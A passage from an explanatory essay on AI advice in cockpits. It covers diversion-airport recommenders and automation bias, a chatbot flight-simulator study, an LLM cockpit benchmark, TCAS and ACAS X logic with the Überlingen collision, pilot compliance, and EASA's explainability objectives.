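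The preparation could also fail to fit the diversion pilots had to make. In the engine-failure scenario, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had flown a long way by the time they turned to the diversion. Before the Hamburg closure, most had prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, which did not help them find a convenient airport near Hamburg.

### How far the Hanover result can be trusted

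The sixfold risk is uncertain because only one pilot in the group without AI chose Hanover. If a second had done so, the ratio would have fallen to three and the result would not have been significant. The 95% interval for the ratio, 0.92 to 39.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The p-value of 0.02 comes from a different, one-sided test of only whether AI made things worse. A standard correction for comparing three AI versions with the baseline would raise it to 0.06.

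The gap between no AI and recommendations also depends on the measure. Two of the seven pilots without AI who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, and did not give traffic as a reason. Counting only pilots who thought of traffic narrows the gap to five without AI against two with recommendations, which chance alone could produce fairly easily. The evidence that the combined version works better than plain recommendations is no stronger. Three pilots chose Hanover with the combined version and six with plain recommendations, and chance would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

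When pilots asked what their company wanted, the researchers named Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf, so a pilot who chose Hanover could have been following the airline as much as the AI assistant. All four groups could get the same answer, so company preference can't by itself explain why the groups differed. But it may have strengthened the AI's recommendation, since a pilot who hears the same airport from the app and the company may treat that as two independent opinions. Fewer pilots might have followed the bad advice if the company had not also named Hanover.

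The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. It scored each airport by a weighted sum and penalised a missed criterion more than it rewarded a comfortable margin. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with so many criteria, a pilot would find the formula as hard to follow as a neural network. The comparison is reasonable for the Hanover error, because any ranking can omit a relevant factor. The experiment provides less evidence about the erratic errors of learned systems, which may be easier or harder to spot.

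Finally, the pilots flew alone. A colleague in the other seat might have mentioned the traffic, although Skitka's experiments with pairs are a reason not to count on it. But these pilots had used the assistant for less than two hours, and an airline crew that had seen it work well for months might rely on it more.

The experiment was small, so its result is best read as a plausible warning. The main support for that result comes from an older experiment with a similar design.

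### Thirty pilots and a line of storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots had to sketch each new route themselves, while the computer worked out fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as the computer detected a problem.

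One flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to expose a weakness in the software, which treated the weather forecast as certain. The computer suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily merge. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this path, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who received its suggestion automatically.

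Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same study, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, and a difference that small would often arise by chance. A similar pattern appeared at Hanover thirty years later with different pilots, software and decisions, so the two experiments together are better evidence than either alone.

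The pilots' remarks as they worked are more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically also explored a different kind of route in detail, so most were not accepting it blindly. Several sketched a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then defaulted to the computer's eastern route without examining it as strictly. At least one said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

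An easier case shows how sketching affected what pilots noticed. Pilots who sketched a route around a storm on the way to Chicago had to choose each leg on a close-up map. They saw how near one leg came to the storm and wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. Six of these ten pilots chose a wider detour. Nearly all the pilots who did not sketch accepted the computer's tighter route after viewing it on a map of the whole country. The extra caution came from having to build the route step by step, though it brought no benefit here because both routes were acceptable.

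Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow a label for this. They preferred to explain which display the pilot was looking at, and with what goal, when the uncertainty should have become obvious, which also gives a designer something to change.

### What recommendations do well

Computer suggestions are still useful, because pilots can choose poor routes when they work everything out for themselves. In another of the 1994 cases, a storm between Oakland and Chicago left room to pass on either side. The southern gap looked easier, but it led into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, and three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. With computer suggestions available, 19 of 20 went north. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. In the San Antonio case, one pilot sketching a route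 went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed.

There are too many possible routes for a person to search well, and a computer checks the wind every time. The same applies to diversions, where a crew may have dozens of airports within reach and little time. A pilot in the 2024 study pointed out that a crew could spend hours on FOR-DEC but have fuel for only half an hour. Without a recommendation, a crew under such pressure will often guess or choose the airport the captain knows best.

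Recommendations also reduce clutter. Fourteen of Zhang's 32 pilots said a ranking or recommendations helped them focus quickly on good options, and six complained that the full table was overwhelming. Four noted that the AI could correct human mistakes, for instance by pointing out a good airport the crew did not know. Djartov's *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* reports that pilots who tried a similar system at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) also appreciated having more options to analyse.

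The four pilots consulted before the main study would have avoided Casablanca, the nearest airport, because they preferred to stay in Europe. Some pilots in the main study called this preference common but unwarranted. An AI recommendation could help a crew overcome it, but the benefit is hard to prove because a table sorted by flying time was enough for the pilots without AI to choose Casablanca as well.

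Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. The pilots agreed much more about the table itself, with 30 naming the quick overview of information as the greatest benefit. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), project co-lead Dominik Niedermeier describes the same wish, for a system that prepares and displays all the information a diversion requires.

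Several pilots suggested keeping recommendations but delaying them until the pilot has reached a decision. One compared this to good practice between captain and first officer. A captain who opens with "I think we should go there" will usually hear agreement, so a careful captain asks for the first officer's view before giving one. The drawback is that crews get no help from the app while they are deciding, which is when hurried crews most need it.

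One compromise is to let pilots edit the criteria behind the ranking, as Zhang's assistant did. Some pilots relaxed a criterion to see whether their favoured airport would rise. One could not get his airport to the top however he changed the settings, and that made him reconsider. The recommendation served as a second opinion on a view he already held. The risk is that a determined pilot keeps adjusting the criteria until his preferred airport ranks first, then treats the result as confirmation.

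### Ranking airports, and what the ranking leaves out

DLR has built several diversion assistants, and one of them shows how a ranking can go wrong even when its data are correct. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, in *DLR Project NICo*, describe a tablet app that ranks airports by distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and stop margin, which is the runway left over after the aircraft has stopped. All four count equally unless the pilot changes the weights. The method scores each airport by how close it comes to an imaginary airport with the best value on every criterion, and how far it is from one with the worst:

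score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from best)

Suppose each criterion runs from 0 for the worst airport on the list to 1 for the best. Airport A is the best on distance, fuel and crosswind but has the smallest stop margin, so its values are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Airport B's values are all 0.6. A is about 1.73 from the worst case and 1 from the best, which gives it a score of 0.63. B is 1.2 from the worst and 0.8 from the best, which gives it 0.60. The app would put A first, although a captain landing with faulty flaps on a wet evening might care most about stop margin. A formula that penalises shortfalls heavily, like the one in Zhang's assistant, makes this ranking less likely.

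Seven two-pilot crews tried the app in a full-motion A320 simulator, in a scenario with jammed flaps and bad weather. They used the ranking within their normal FOR-DEC discussion and said it mattered to them that they could follow how it worked. Reported workload averaged 7.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. González Cabeza and colleagues take this as a sign that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it, and the low score may instead reflect an easy scenario, since the fault was not urgent.

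When Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz demonstrated an earlier prototype to 14 pilots online for *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, 13 said that its filter for airports suited to their airline did not cover what an airline needs. The pilots suggested adding criteria such as airline-specific maintenance, ground handling for the aircraft type, medical care and a second runway in case the first closed. Developers can add these, and the fuller list will catch more problems, but it may also make the ranking look complete and so give the crew less reason to ask what is missing.

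Another approach is to learn the criteria from pilots. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares models trained on 7,140 diversion decisions, which the researchers generated from a survey of professional pilots' preferences. Such a model could learn considerations that nobody thought to write down, but also pilots' prejudices. For example, a model trained on the four pilots who preferred Faro might rank Casablanca too low.

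DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System helps pilots gather facts and evaluate options in an emergency, which is the first half of the FOR-DEC decision procedure. In *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024), seven airline pilots used it in five simulated emergencies. The pilots agreed that it helped them choose an airport and led them to consider more options and factors. However, some misread parts of the display. Small arrows showed how much weight the AI gave each factor, but some pilots thought they forecast how conditions would change.

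Würfel and Flemisch had not yet compared crews with and without the system. Pilots' approval is useful for improving an app but weak evidence that the app is safe, because a pilot who has followed bad advice without noticing will also report that it was helpful. A stronger test would include a comparison group and some recommendations that are wrong for reasons the screen does not show. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) studied how another cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, affected the workload and situational awareness of 21 commercial pilots.

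### A chatbot in the cockpit

Diversion apps only choose an airport from a list. A language model will answer almost any question, and a developer can easily install one in a cockpit. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested what might happen if one did. They asked 23 volunteers, many of them private pilots, to use a home flight simulator to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded Beech G36, a light aircraft. The temperature was 39°C, and hot, thin air reduces engine power and lift. The scenario closely followed real accidents.

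Some pilots had a chatbot that answered questions by text or voice. It ran on Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and could search a library that included the aircraft's manual. The others had LISA, an agent that read the aircraft's instruments, compared its state with past accident reports and gave short warnings without being asked. Pilots in both groups knew only that they were testing some form of automated assistance.

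In one scenario, the engine was running slightly below its normal speed, and the only safe response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the next scenario, the engine was sound, but the pilot had two attempts to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb to 14,500 feet. Four of the eleven pilots with the chatbot succeeded, compared with all of those with LISA.

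By then, nine of the eleven had stopped using the chatbot, many because they found it too wordy. The two who still consulted it received wrong advice on the flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but in these conditions the G36 needs them fully up. The chatbot gave the answer that suits most light aircraft, which the pilots already suspected was correct. An unsure pilot who gets a confident but wrong confirmation is worse off than one who stays unsure and checks the manual.

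Arnold and colleagues write in the abstract that the chatbot "led directly" to the two crashes, but in the results section they write first that its advice contributed to them, and then that settling a pilot's doubts resulted in a crash. "Contributed" fits the evidence best, because five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot also crashed. If two of the eleven pilots were picked at random, there would be a 38% chance that both were among the seven who crashed. The wrong flap setting reduced the aircraft's performance, but nobody can tell whether the two pilots who followed the advice would still have crashed with the right setting.

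A more basic gap is that no group flew without an assistant. The experiment shows that pilots did far better with LISA than with the chatbot, but it cannot show whether the chatbot was worse than no assistant. Most pilots had abandoned the chatbot by the second scenario, so their results may be close to those of unaided pilots.

The comparison also favoured LISA, which worked from reports of the kind of accident the scenarios recreated. It had live data from the aircraft and raised the engine problem itself, whereas chatbot users had to suspect a problem before asking about it. That last difference probably matters most. A chatbot can suit forward reasoning because pilots decide what to ask, but it can't help with a fact they haven't thought to look for. Arnold and colleagues also excluded anyone who refused to fly in such conditions, although refusing was a safe decision that good advice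 might encourage.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2024. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer ones in a simulated cockpit, on 73 emergency tasks based on the handbooks of two light aircraft. The models read instruments and set switches, while a pilot was assumed to be flying. To pass, a model had to reach every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety rule. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, passed 72.6% of its runs and broke a safety rule in fewer than 3%. The pass rate is a poor guide to what a finished product could do, because the models had to work without the handbook procedures, which a real cockpit assistant would presumably have, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

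In nine out of ten of its failed runs, the best model achieved the critical goals but left other required steps undone. For a pilot taking advice, a missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the screen looks odd. Some errors, like the flap advice at Telluride, came from reasoning that makes sense for aircraft in general but contradicts the handbook for the particular type.

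The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.6-sol completed only 53% of the tasks on all three attempts. If its failures had been random, the figure would have been about 38%, so they were concentrated in certain tasks, some of which testing could identify in advance. But on other tasks it carried out the full procedure in one run and skipped a step in the next. A pilot who received perfect advice on one of those emergencies in training could not assume the model would give the same advice in flight.

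## Advice that pilots are meant to obey at once

A captain choosing a diversion airport has time to question the app's advice, consult someone else and change the plan. A crew on a collision course may have half a minute before the aircraft meet, and any time they spend questioning the advice delays their climb. Most airliners therefore carry a collision-avoidance system whose instructions pilots must follow before discussing them.

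### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

The system is TCAS II, the most common form of what international standards call an airborne collision avoidance system, or ACAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the body that coordinates European air traffic management, explains its logic in detail. About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. The replies give each aircraft's altitude and distance, and successive replies show how fast the gap is closing:

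time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

TCAS bases its alerts on the time left before aircraft meet, because a fixed distance would give too little warning of a fast jet and too much of a slow light aircraft. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so when they are 12 nautical miles apart, they are 48 seconds from meeting.

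At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still converging with about 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. At low altitude, the traffic advisory can come as late as 25 seconds before the closest approach, and the resolution advisory as late as 15 seconds.

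To choose an order, TCAS first projects a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute and normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical room, avoiding a path across the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then picks the mildest order that leaves enough room (600 feet at most cruising levels). Often "level off" is enough. TCAS repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the order.

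These projections assume a pilot who reacts within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity. Starting from level flight with 35 seconds left, that pilot gains about 710 feet by the closest approach. A pilot who thinks for another ten seconds gains only about 460, short of the TCAS target of 600 feet. If the order is strengthened or reversed, the pilot has two and a half seconds to react.

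When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to detect a threat picks a direction and transmits a restriction, such as "do not pass above". The second must then choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number reverses its order.

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over the advisory. A pilot who can't comply must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO (2022), the UN's civil aviation agency, warns that an opposite manoeuvre is especially dangerous when the two aircraft have coordinated their advisories, because the other crew is manoeuvring on the assumption that both will comply.

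### How ACAS X derives its advice

Engineers wrote the rules and thresholds in TCAS by hand. In its successor, ACAS X, most of the logic is a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers supply a statistical model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each outcome, large for a collision and smaller for needless alerts and reversals. The computer then uses dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to calculate the expected penalty for each possible action in each situation. The table defines a situation by the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds and any order already in force.

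In flight, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, estimates the positions of the two aircraft, allowing for sensor error. It then looks up the expected penalty for each possible action and chooses the lowest, which may mean staying silent. In a simplified example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, an order to climb carries a penalty of 10, and climbing removes the danger. Staying silent then has the lower expected penalty as long as the risk of collision is below one in 1,000.

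In European simulations of 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 for TCAS. When pilots followed the advisories, 4.9% of the original collision risk remained with TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% with ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. However, ACAS Xa issued an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that the aircraft were converging very slowly in all the encounters where ACAS Xa issued none, and that safety was not reduced. European authorities approved ACAS Xa for use in March 2025.

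### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 bound for Barcelona with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
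|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The pilot starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

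The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. Three seconds after TCAS ordered a climb, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the order. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped steepening. But the controller repeated his order to descend and described traffic to the right, although the Boeing was on the left, and the pilot pushed forward again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

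The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and died because the Tupolev's crew did not. The recorded paths suggest that if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS too and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Since either response would have worked if both crews had followed it, the accident is a reason to have a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to each crew.

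In 2002 the rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. BFU found the regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. It also faulted the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating, for years, one controller working alone at night while the other rested. In January 2001, two aircraft had nearly collided in Japan after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the late evasive manoeuvres injured 100 people. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation website, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to put a resolution advisory above a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

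A flaw in the software also kept it from reversing a failing order when the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they can when both descend together. The next version, 7.1, detects this. In a case like Überlingen, it can change the complying crew's order from descend to climb if ten seconds have passed since the first order and at least four remain.

### How often pilots comply

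EUROCONTROL's most recently reported monitoring uses radar records from the late 2010s, covering about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. The records contain 1,242 initial resolution advisories, or one every 7,250 flight hours. When an advisory required a response, 55% of pilots were following it correctly after eight seconds and 54% after twelve.

This scoring allows for the time an aircraft needs to go from descending to climbing. Drozdowski and Michalski apparently scored the same records more strictly in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*. They found that pilots followed only 38% of orders and either ignored 58% or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. Compliance was especially poor for the most demanding orders, "climb" and "descend". FlightGlobal, a trade publication, reports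 that it never exceeded 30% for these orders and that up to 22% of pilots flew the wrong way.

A single compliance rate counts minor and dangerous failures together. A pilot who climbs at 1,200 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may count as noncompliant but still gain most of the intended separation, while one who descends when told to climb makes a collision more likely. The rate also depends on how compliance is measured. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment in which pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that advisories were active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

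Radar shows what the aircraft did but not why, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the monitoring, states that the study did not look into reasons. EUROCONTROL names three main causes of noncompliance from experience: pilots misread or mishear the order, give priority to the controller, or see an aircraft and avoid it in their own way. Avoiding an aircraft by sight is risky because it may not be the one that triggered the order, and its crew may be responding to an order of their own.

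Some errors come from the wording of the orders. An older one, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant "climb or descend more slowly", but Drozdowski found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots did the reverse. TCAS version 7.1 replaced that order with "level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre. Training is also a weak point. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise orders that take them across the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

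### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Pilots may also ignore orders because most turn out to be unnecessary. Signal detection theory, a framework for judging decisions made on uncertain evidence, helps explain why. An alarm can err by sounding when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by staying silent when there is (a miss). Its designers choose a threshold, the amount of evidence needed to set it off. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error requires distinguishing danger from safety more accurately, for example with better sensors.

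The outcome also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is. When danger is rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose aircraft pass near each other a million times, and 100 of these encounters would end in a collision if nobody acted. An alarm that catches 99% of the dangerous encounters and sounds in 0.5% of the harmless ones would give 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

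| Alarm | Collisions caught | Collisions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Higher threshold | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
| Better sensor | 99 | 1 | 500 | 17% |

Even the better sensor is wrong five times out of six, because harmless encounters outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one.

Obeying the original alarm still makes sense. For each collision it prevents, crews make about 50 unnecessary manoeuvres, most of which change the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and give the controller some extra work. Saving an airliner full of people justifies that disruption, provided the manoeuvres rarely cause new conflicts.

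TCAS, the collision avoidance system, also gives pilots orders that turn out to be unnecessary. In Europe, more than two-thirds of these orders, called resolution advisories, come while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must maintain. Typically, an aircraft is climbing fast and its autopilot is about to level it off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it projects the climb onwards and issues an order. EUROCONTROL calls an order like this a nuisance if the aircraft would have passed well clear anyway, and reserves "false" for orders caused by a tracking error or malfunction. At the time, a pilot can't tell either kind from an order given in a real emergency.

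### From false alarms to under-reliance

People who hear many needless alarms may start to doubt the next one. Researchers often call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is a form of under-reliance, which means rejecting advice one should follow. Pilots have little chance to correct it through experience. Short-haul crews receive a resolution advisory about once in 3,000 flights, so a pilot who makes 600 flights a year would get one every five years or so. If only 2% of advisories were necessary, as in the example, the pilot would get a necessary one about once every 250 years.

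Developers have worried about needless alarms from the start. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, prototype collision-avoidance systems worked in staged encounters, but the evaluators concluded that in busy airspace they would sound so often that crews would stop trusting them. Ground-proximity warnings now have a similar problem, because false satellite signals can trigger them in cruise, far above any terrain. Crews have good reason to disbelieve these warnings, and repeated ones might slow their response to a real one at low altitude. A false warning also immediately reduces protection against collisions, because TCAS gives no resolution advisories during a ground-proximity warning or for ten seconds afterwards.

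The evidence that needless alarms cause today's poor compliance is indirect. The explanation fits pilots who ignore an order because they can see the traffic and judge the gap sufficient. But a pilot who merely doubts an order would be more likely to do nothing than to fly the opposite way, so wrong-way responses probably have more to do with confusion or a competing instruction. If needless alarms are an important cause of poor compliance, pilots should comply more often once ACAS Xa has eliminated most of them.

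### Does obedience remove human oversight?

An order to climb leaves the pilot almost no discretion, so a critic could reasonably say the pilot has become another part of the control system while remaining responsible for the flight.

Defenders of the rule reply that people oversee TCAS before and after the emergency. Engineers test the logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters, authorities certify it, and analysts study recordings of real orders. These people can find faults that a single crew could not. In the five years after Überlingen, monitoring revealed eight more cases of the same failure in the reversal logic in European airspace. It also showed that crews at different airlines misunderstood "adjust vertical speed".

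This kind of oversight is slow, however, and crews remain exposed to known flaws until an update reaches their aircraft. The reversal flaw contributed to the Überlingen collision in 2002, the standard that fixed it appeared in 2008, and Europe did not require the new version across its airliner fleet until December 2015. The older version 7.0 is still used in the United States and elsewhere.

Pilots also have to check that TCAS is working and in the right mode, because otherwise they may get no order to obey. In 2006, two aircraft collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, after one crew failed to notice that their transponder had stopped working, which made them invisible to the other aircraft's TCAS. In the European radar data, about 0.6% of flights had TCAS in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no orders. Most of those crews had probably selected it by mistake. The traffic display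 looks normal in that mode, so the error is easy to miss.

The defenders have the better argument, but only where the monitoring takes place and leads to repairs. An airline that requires obedience but never checks how its crews respond has removed oversight without replacing it.

### When the autopilot flies the order

Since pilots are meant to obey these orders, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre for them. Airbus offers this function on all its A350s and A380s and on newer A320s and A330s. If the autopilot is on when the order comes, the pilot can leave it on, and the aircraft starts to respond within five seconds. By September 2021, the function was active on about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft. A companion function slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory, which prevents many needless orders. Airbus presents both functions as a remedy for poor compliance.

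When an aircraft follows a TCAS command automatically, it manoeuvres unless the pilot takes over. The pilot has to check that the vertical speed moves into the green band on the display, watch for a stall or terrain warning, tell the controller, and return to the assigned altitude afterwards. The pilot has time to check whether the aircraft is following the command, which is much easier than judging whether the command is right.

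Having the autopilot follow the order should eliminate many wrong-way responses, because the response no longer depends on the pilot hearing "climb" correctly and putting it ahead of a controller's instruction. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic flying raised the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance when the order was to climb across the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots must still fly the manoeuvre by hand when the function is off or missing, and those who rarely do so may get worse at it. For small drones, the designers of the ACAS X family made automatic response the normal setting.

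### When an order justifies obedience

TCAS has several features that together justify obeying without deliberation:

- **Reliability:** if pilots follow it, the logic removes about 95% of the modelled collision risk.
- **Time:** the crew has too little time to work out an answer of its own.
- **Information:** TCAS has the other aircraft's altitude and coordinated order, which the crew may have no way to see at night or in cloud.
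- **Mutual dependence:** the other crew's safety relies on this crew doing what its system ordered.

Captains should not have to obey even an excellent diversion app, because they usually have minutes to check its advice and may often know things that are not in the app.

A learned system could be used in emergencies as short as a TCAS encounter and have information as good as TCAS has, so the difficulty is reliability. ACAS Xa shows that engineers do not have to write every rule by hand. Its table comes from an optimisation, but the table is fixed before flight, uses only a few variables and always gives the same output for the same inputs, which makes thorough testing feasible. A neural network with as few inputs and fixed behaviour might meet the same standard. A network that works from camera images is much harder to test, because nobody can list all the scenes the camera might capture.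 The language models tested on cockpit emergencies are even further from meeting that standard, because their performance varied from one run to the next.

Real flights can't supply the missing evidence quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 real emergencies, testers would need about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. If there is one resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours and 2% of advisories are necessary, as in the example, that would take about 1.1 billion flight hours, or more than 60 years of European air traffic. Developers must therefore rely mostly on simulated encounters, and a learned system may behave differently in encounters that the simulations left out.

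## What the display should show: reasons, confidence, limits and a way to refuse

Few AI systems have proved reliable enough for people to follow their advice the way pilots follow a collision-avoidance order, so the person receiving the advice has to be able to judge it. Much of the information they need must come from the screen, which can show why an airport was ranked first, the system's confidence level, what the system left out, and how to reject the advice. Each of these takes time to read, and some can make people trust the advice more than they should.

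### EASA's ten objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets ten objectives for operational explainability, its term for giving users understandable information about how a system reached its results. The objectives are guidance for companies seeking approval, and they apply from Level 1B upward, where the system starts to support a choice. EASA's examples of Level 1B include an assistant that proposes the best diversion.

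| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out how far each output that matters to the task needs explaining |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether the advice is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Fit the level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust |
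| EXP-14 | Let users change the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations appear |
| EXP-16 | Offer an explanation, or more detail, on request |
| EXP-17 | Make sure explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 | Give users training and procedures for warnings about low confidence or unsuitable conditions |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

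The wording may change in Issue 03, a proposal on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026. The proposal keeps operational explainability and separates it from the technical explanations that engineers and investigators need, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters.

The European research project HAIKU has produced a much longer list. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The project applied them to three prototype assistants: one for a startled pilot, one for diversions and one for controllers in a remote tower. Besides the display, the list covers organisational practices and staff competence, which affect whether people detect AI errors. The design teams found the approach acceptable, but that is not evidence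 that a system meeting all 165 requirements would be safer.

### A form that people read correctly

EASA considers an explanation clear if the user perceives it correctly, understands it in the context of the task, and can act on it. A designer can't establish this by looking at the screen. The designers of DLR's display presumably found it clear, but pilots mistook its small arrows for a forecast. A simple test is to show the display to pilots who didn't help design it and ask them what it means.

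It is hard to notice a message when your eyes are already busy. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that would use the way an aircraft flies to estimate how ice is affecting it. In a survey for the project, 93% of the 386 pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. That works poorly at night, and pilots can't always see the tail.

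The system's proposed display therefore begins with a strip of light across the pilot's forward view. The strip extends to surround the affected instrument, so that one signal both announces a change and shows where to look. The researchers also tested vibrations against the skin with 24 pilots to signal the onset, location and severity of icing, and found them promising. Vibrations can convey only a few meanings, so they are better suited to alerting pilots than to giving them reasons.

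### Reasons that make checking easier

EASA suggests six kinds of content for an explanation:

- the goal behind the advice
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- the steps in its reasoning and the weight of each factor
- the features of the situation it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Some of these explanations expose errors much better than others. If the app's database lacks the notice that closed the long runway, an explanation by weights might show that runway length made up a quarter of the score, which is true but unhelpful. The message "Runway notices last updated 14 hours ago" points the captain directly to the problem.

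Reasons can also increase over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that explanations tend to induce blind trust, even among subject experts. One experiment found that explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that those conditions are common in real work. They think the main obstacle is that people don't engage with the extra information. Most of these experiments used simple, artificial tasks and participants without expertise, so the size of the effect in a cockpit is uncertain.

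An explanation is most likely to help if it makes checking faster. In the earlier example, where the app is wrong once in 200 recommendations, the captain spent 74 minutes on 20-second checks for each error caught. If the explanation puts the latest runway notice beside the recommendation, each check might take five seconds, which would reduce the time per error caught to about 19 minutes. A paragraph on why the airport is excellent would increase that time, because the captain has to read it and then do the same check.

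EASA asks for valid explanations in EXP-17 but doesn't propose a way to show validity, which has two parts: an explanation should be faithful to the calculation and true of the world. "Chosen for its long runway" is faithful if runway length put the airport first, but false if the runway closed last night. One way to test faithfulness is to change the factor that the explanation names. If the explanation for choosing an airport is its short flying time, but adding 20 minutes to that time doesn't change the airport's score, the explanation is unfaithful. Testing truth requires fresh data from another source.

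### Should trusting users get less detail?

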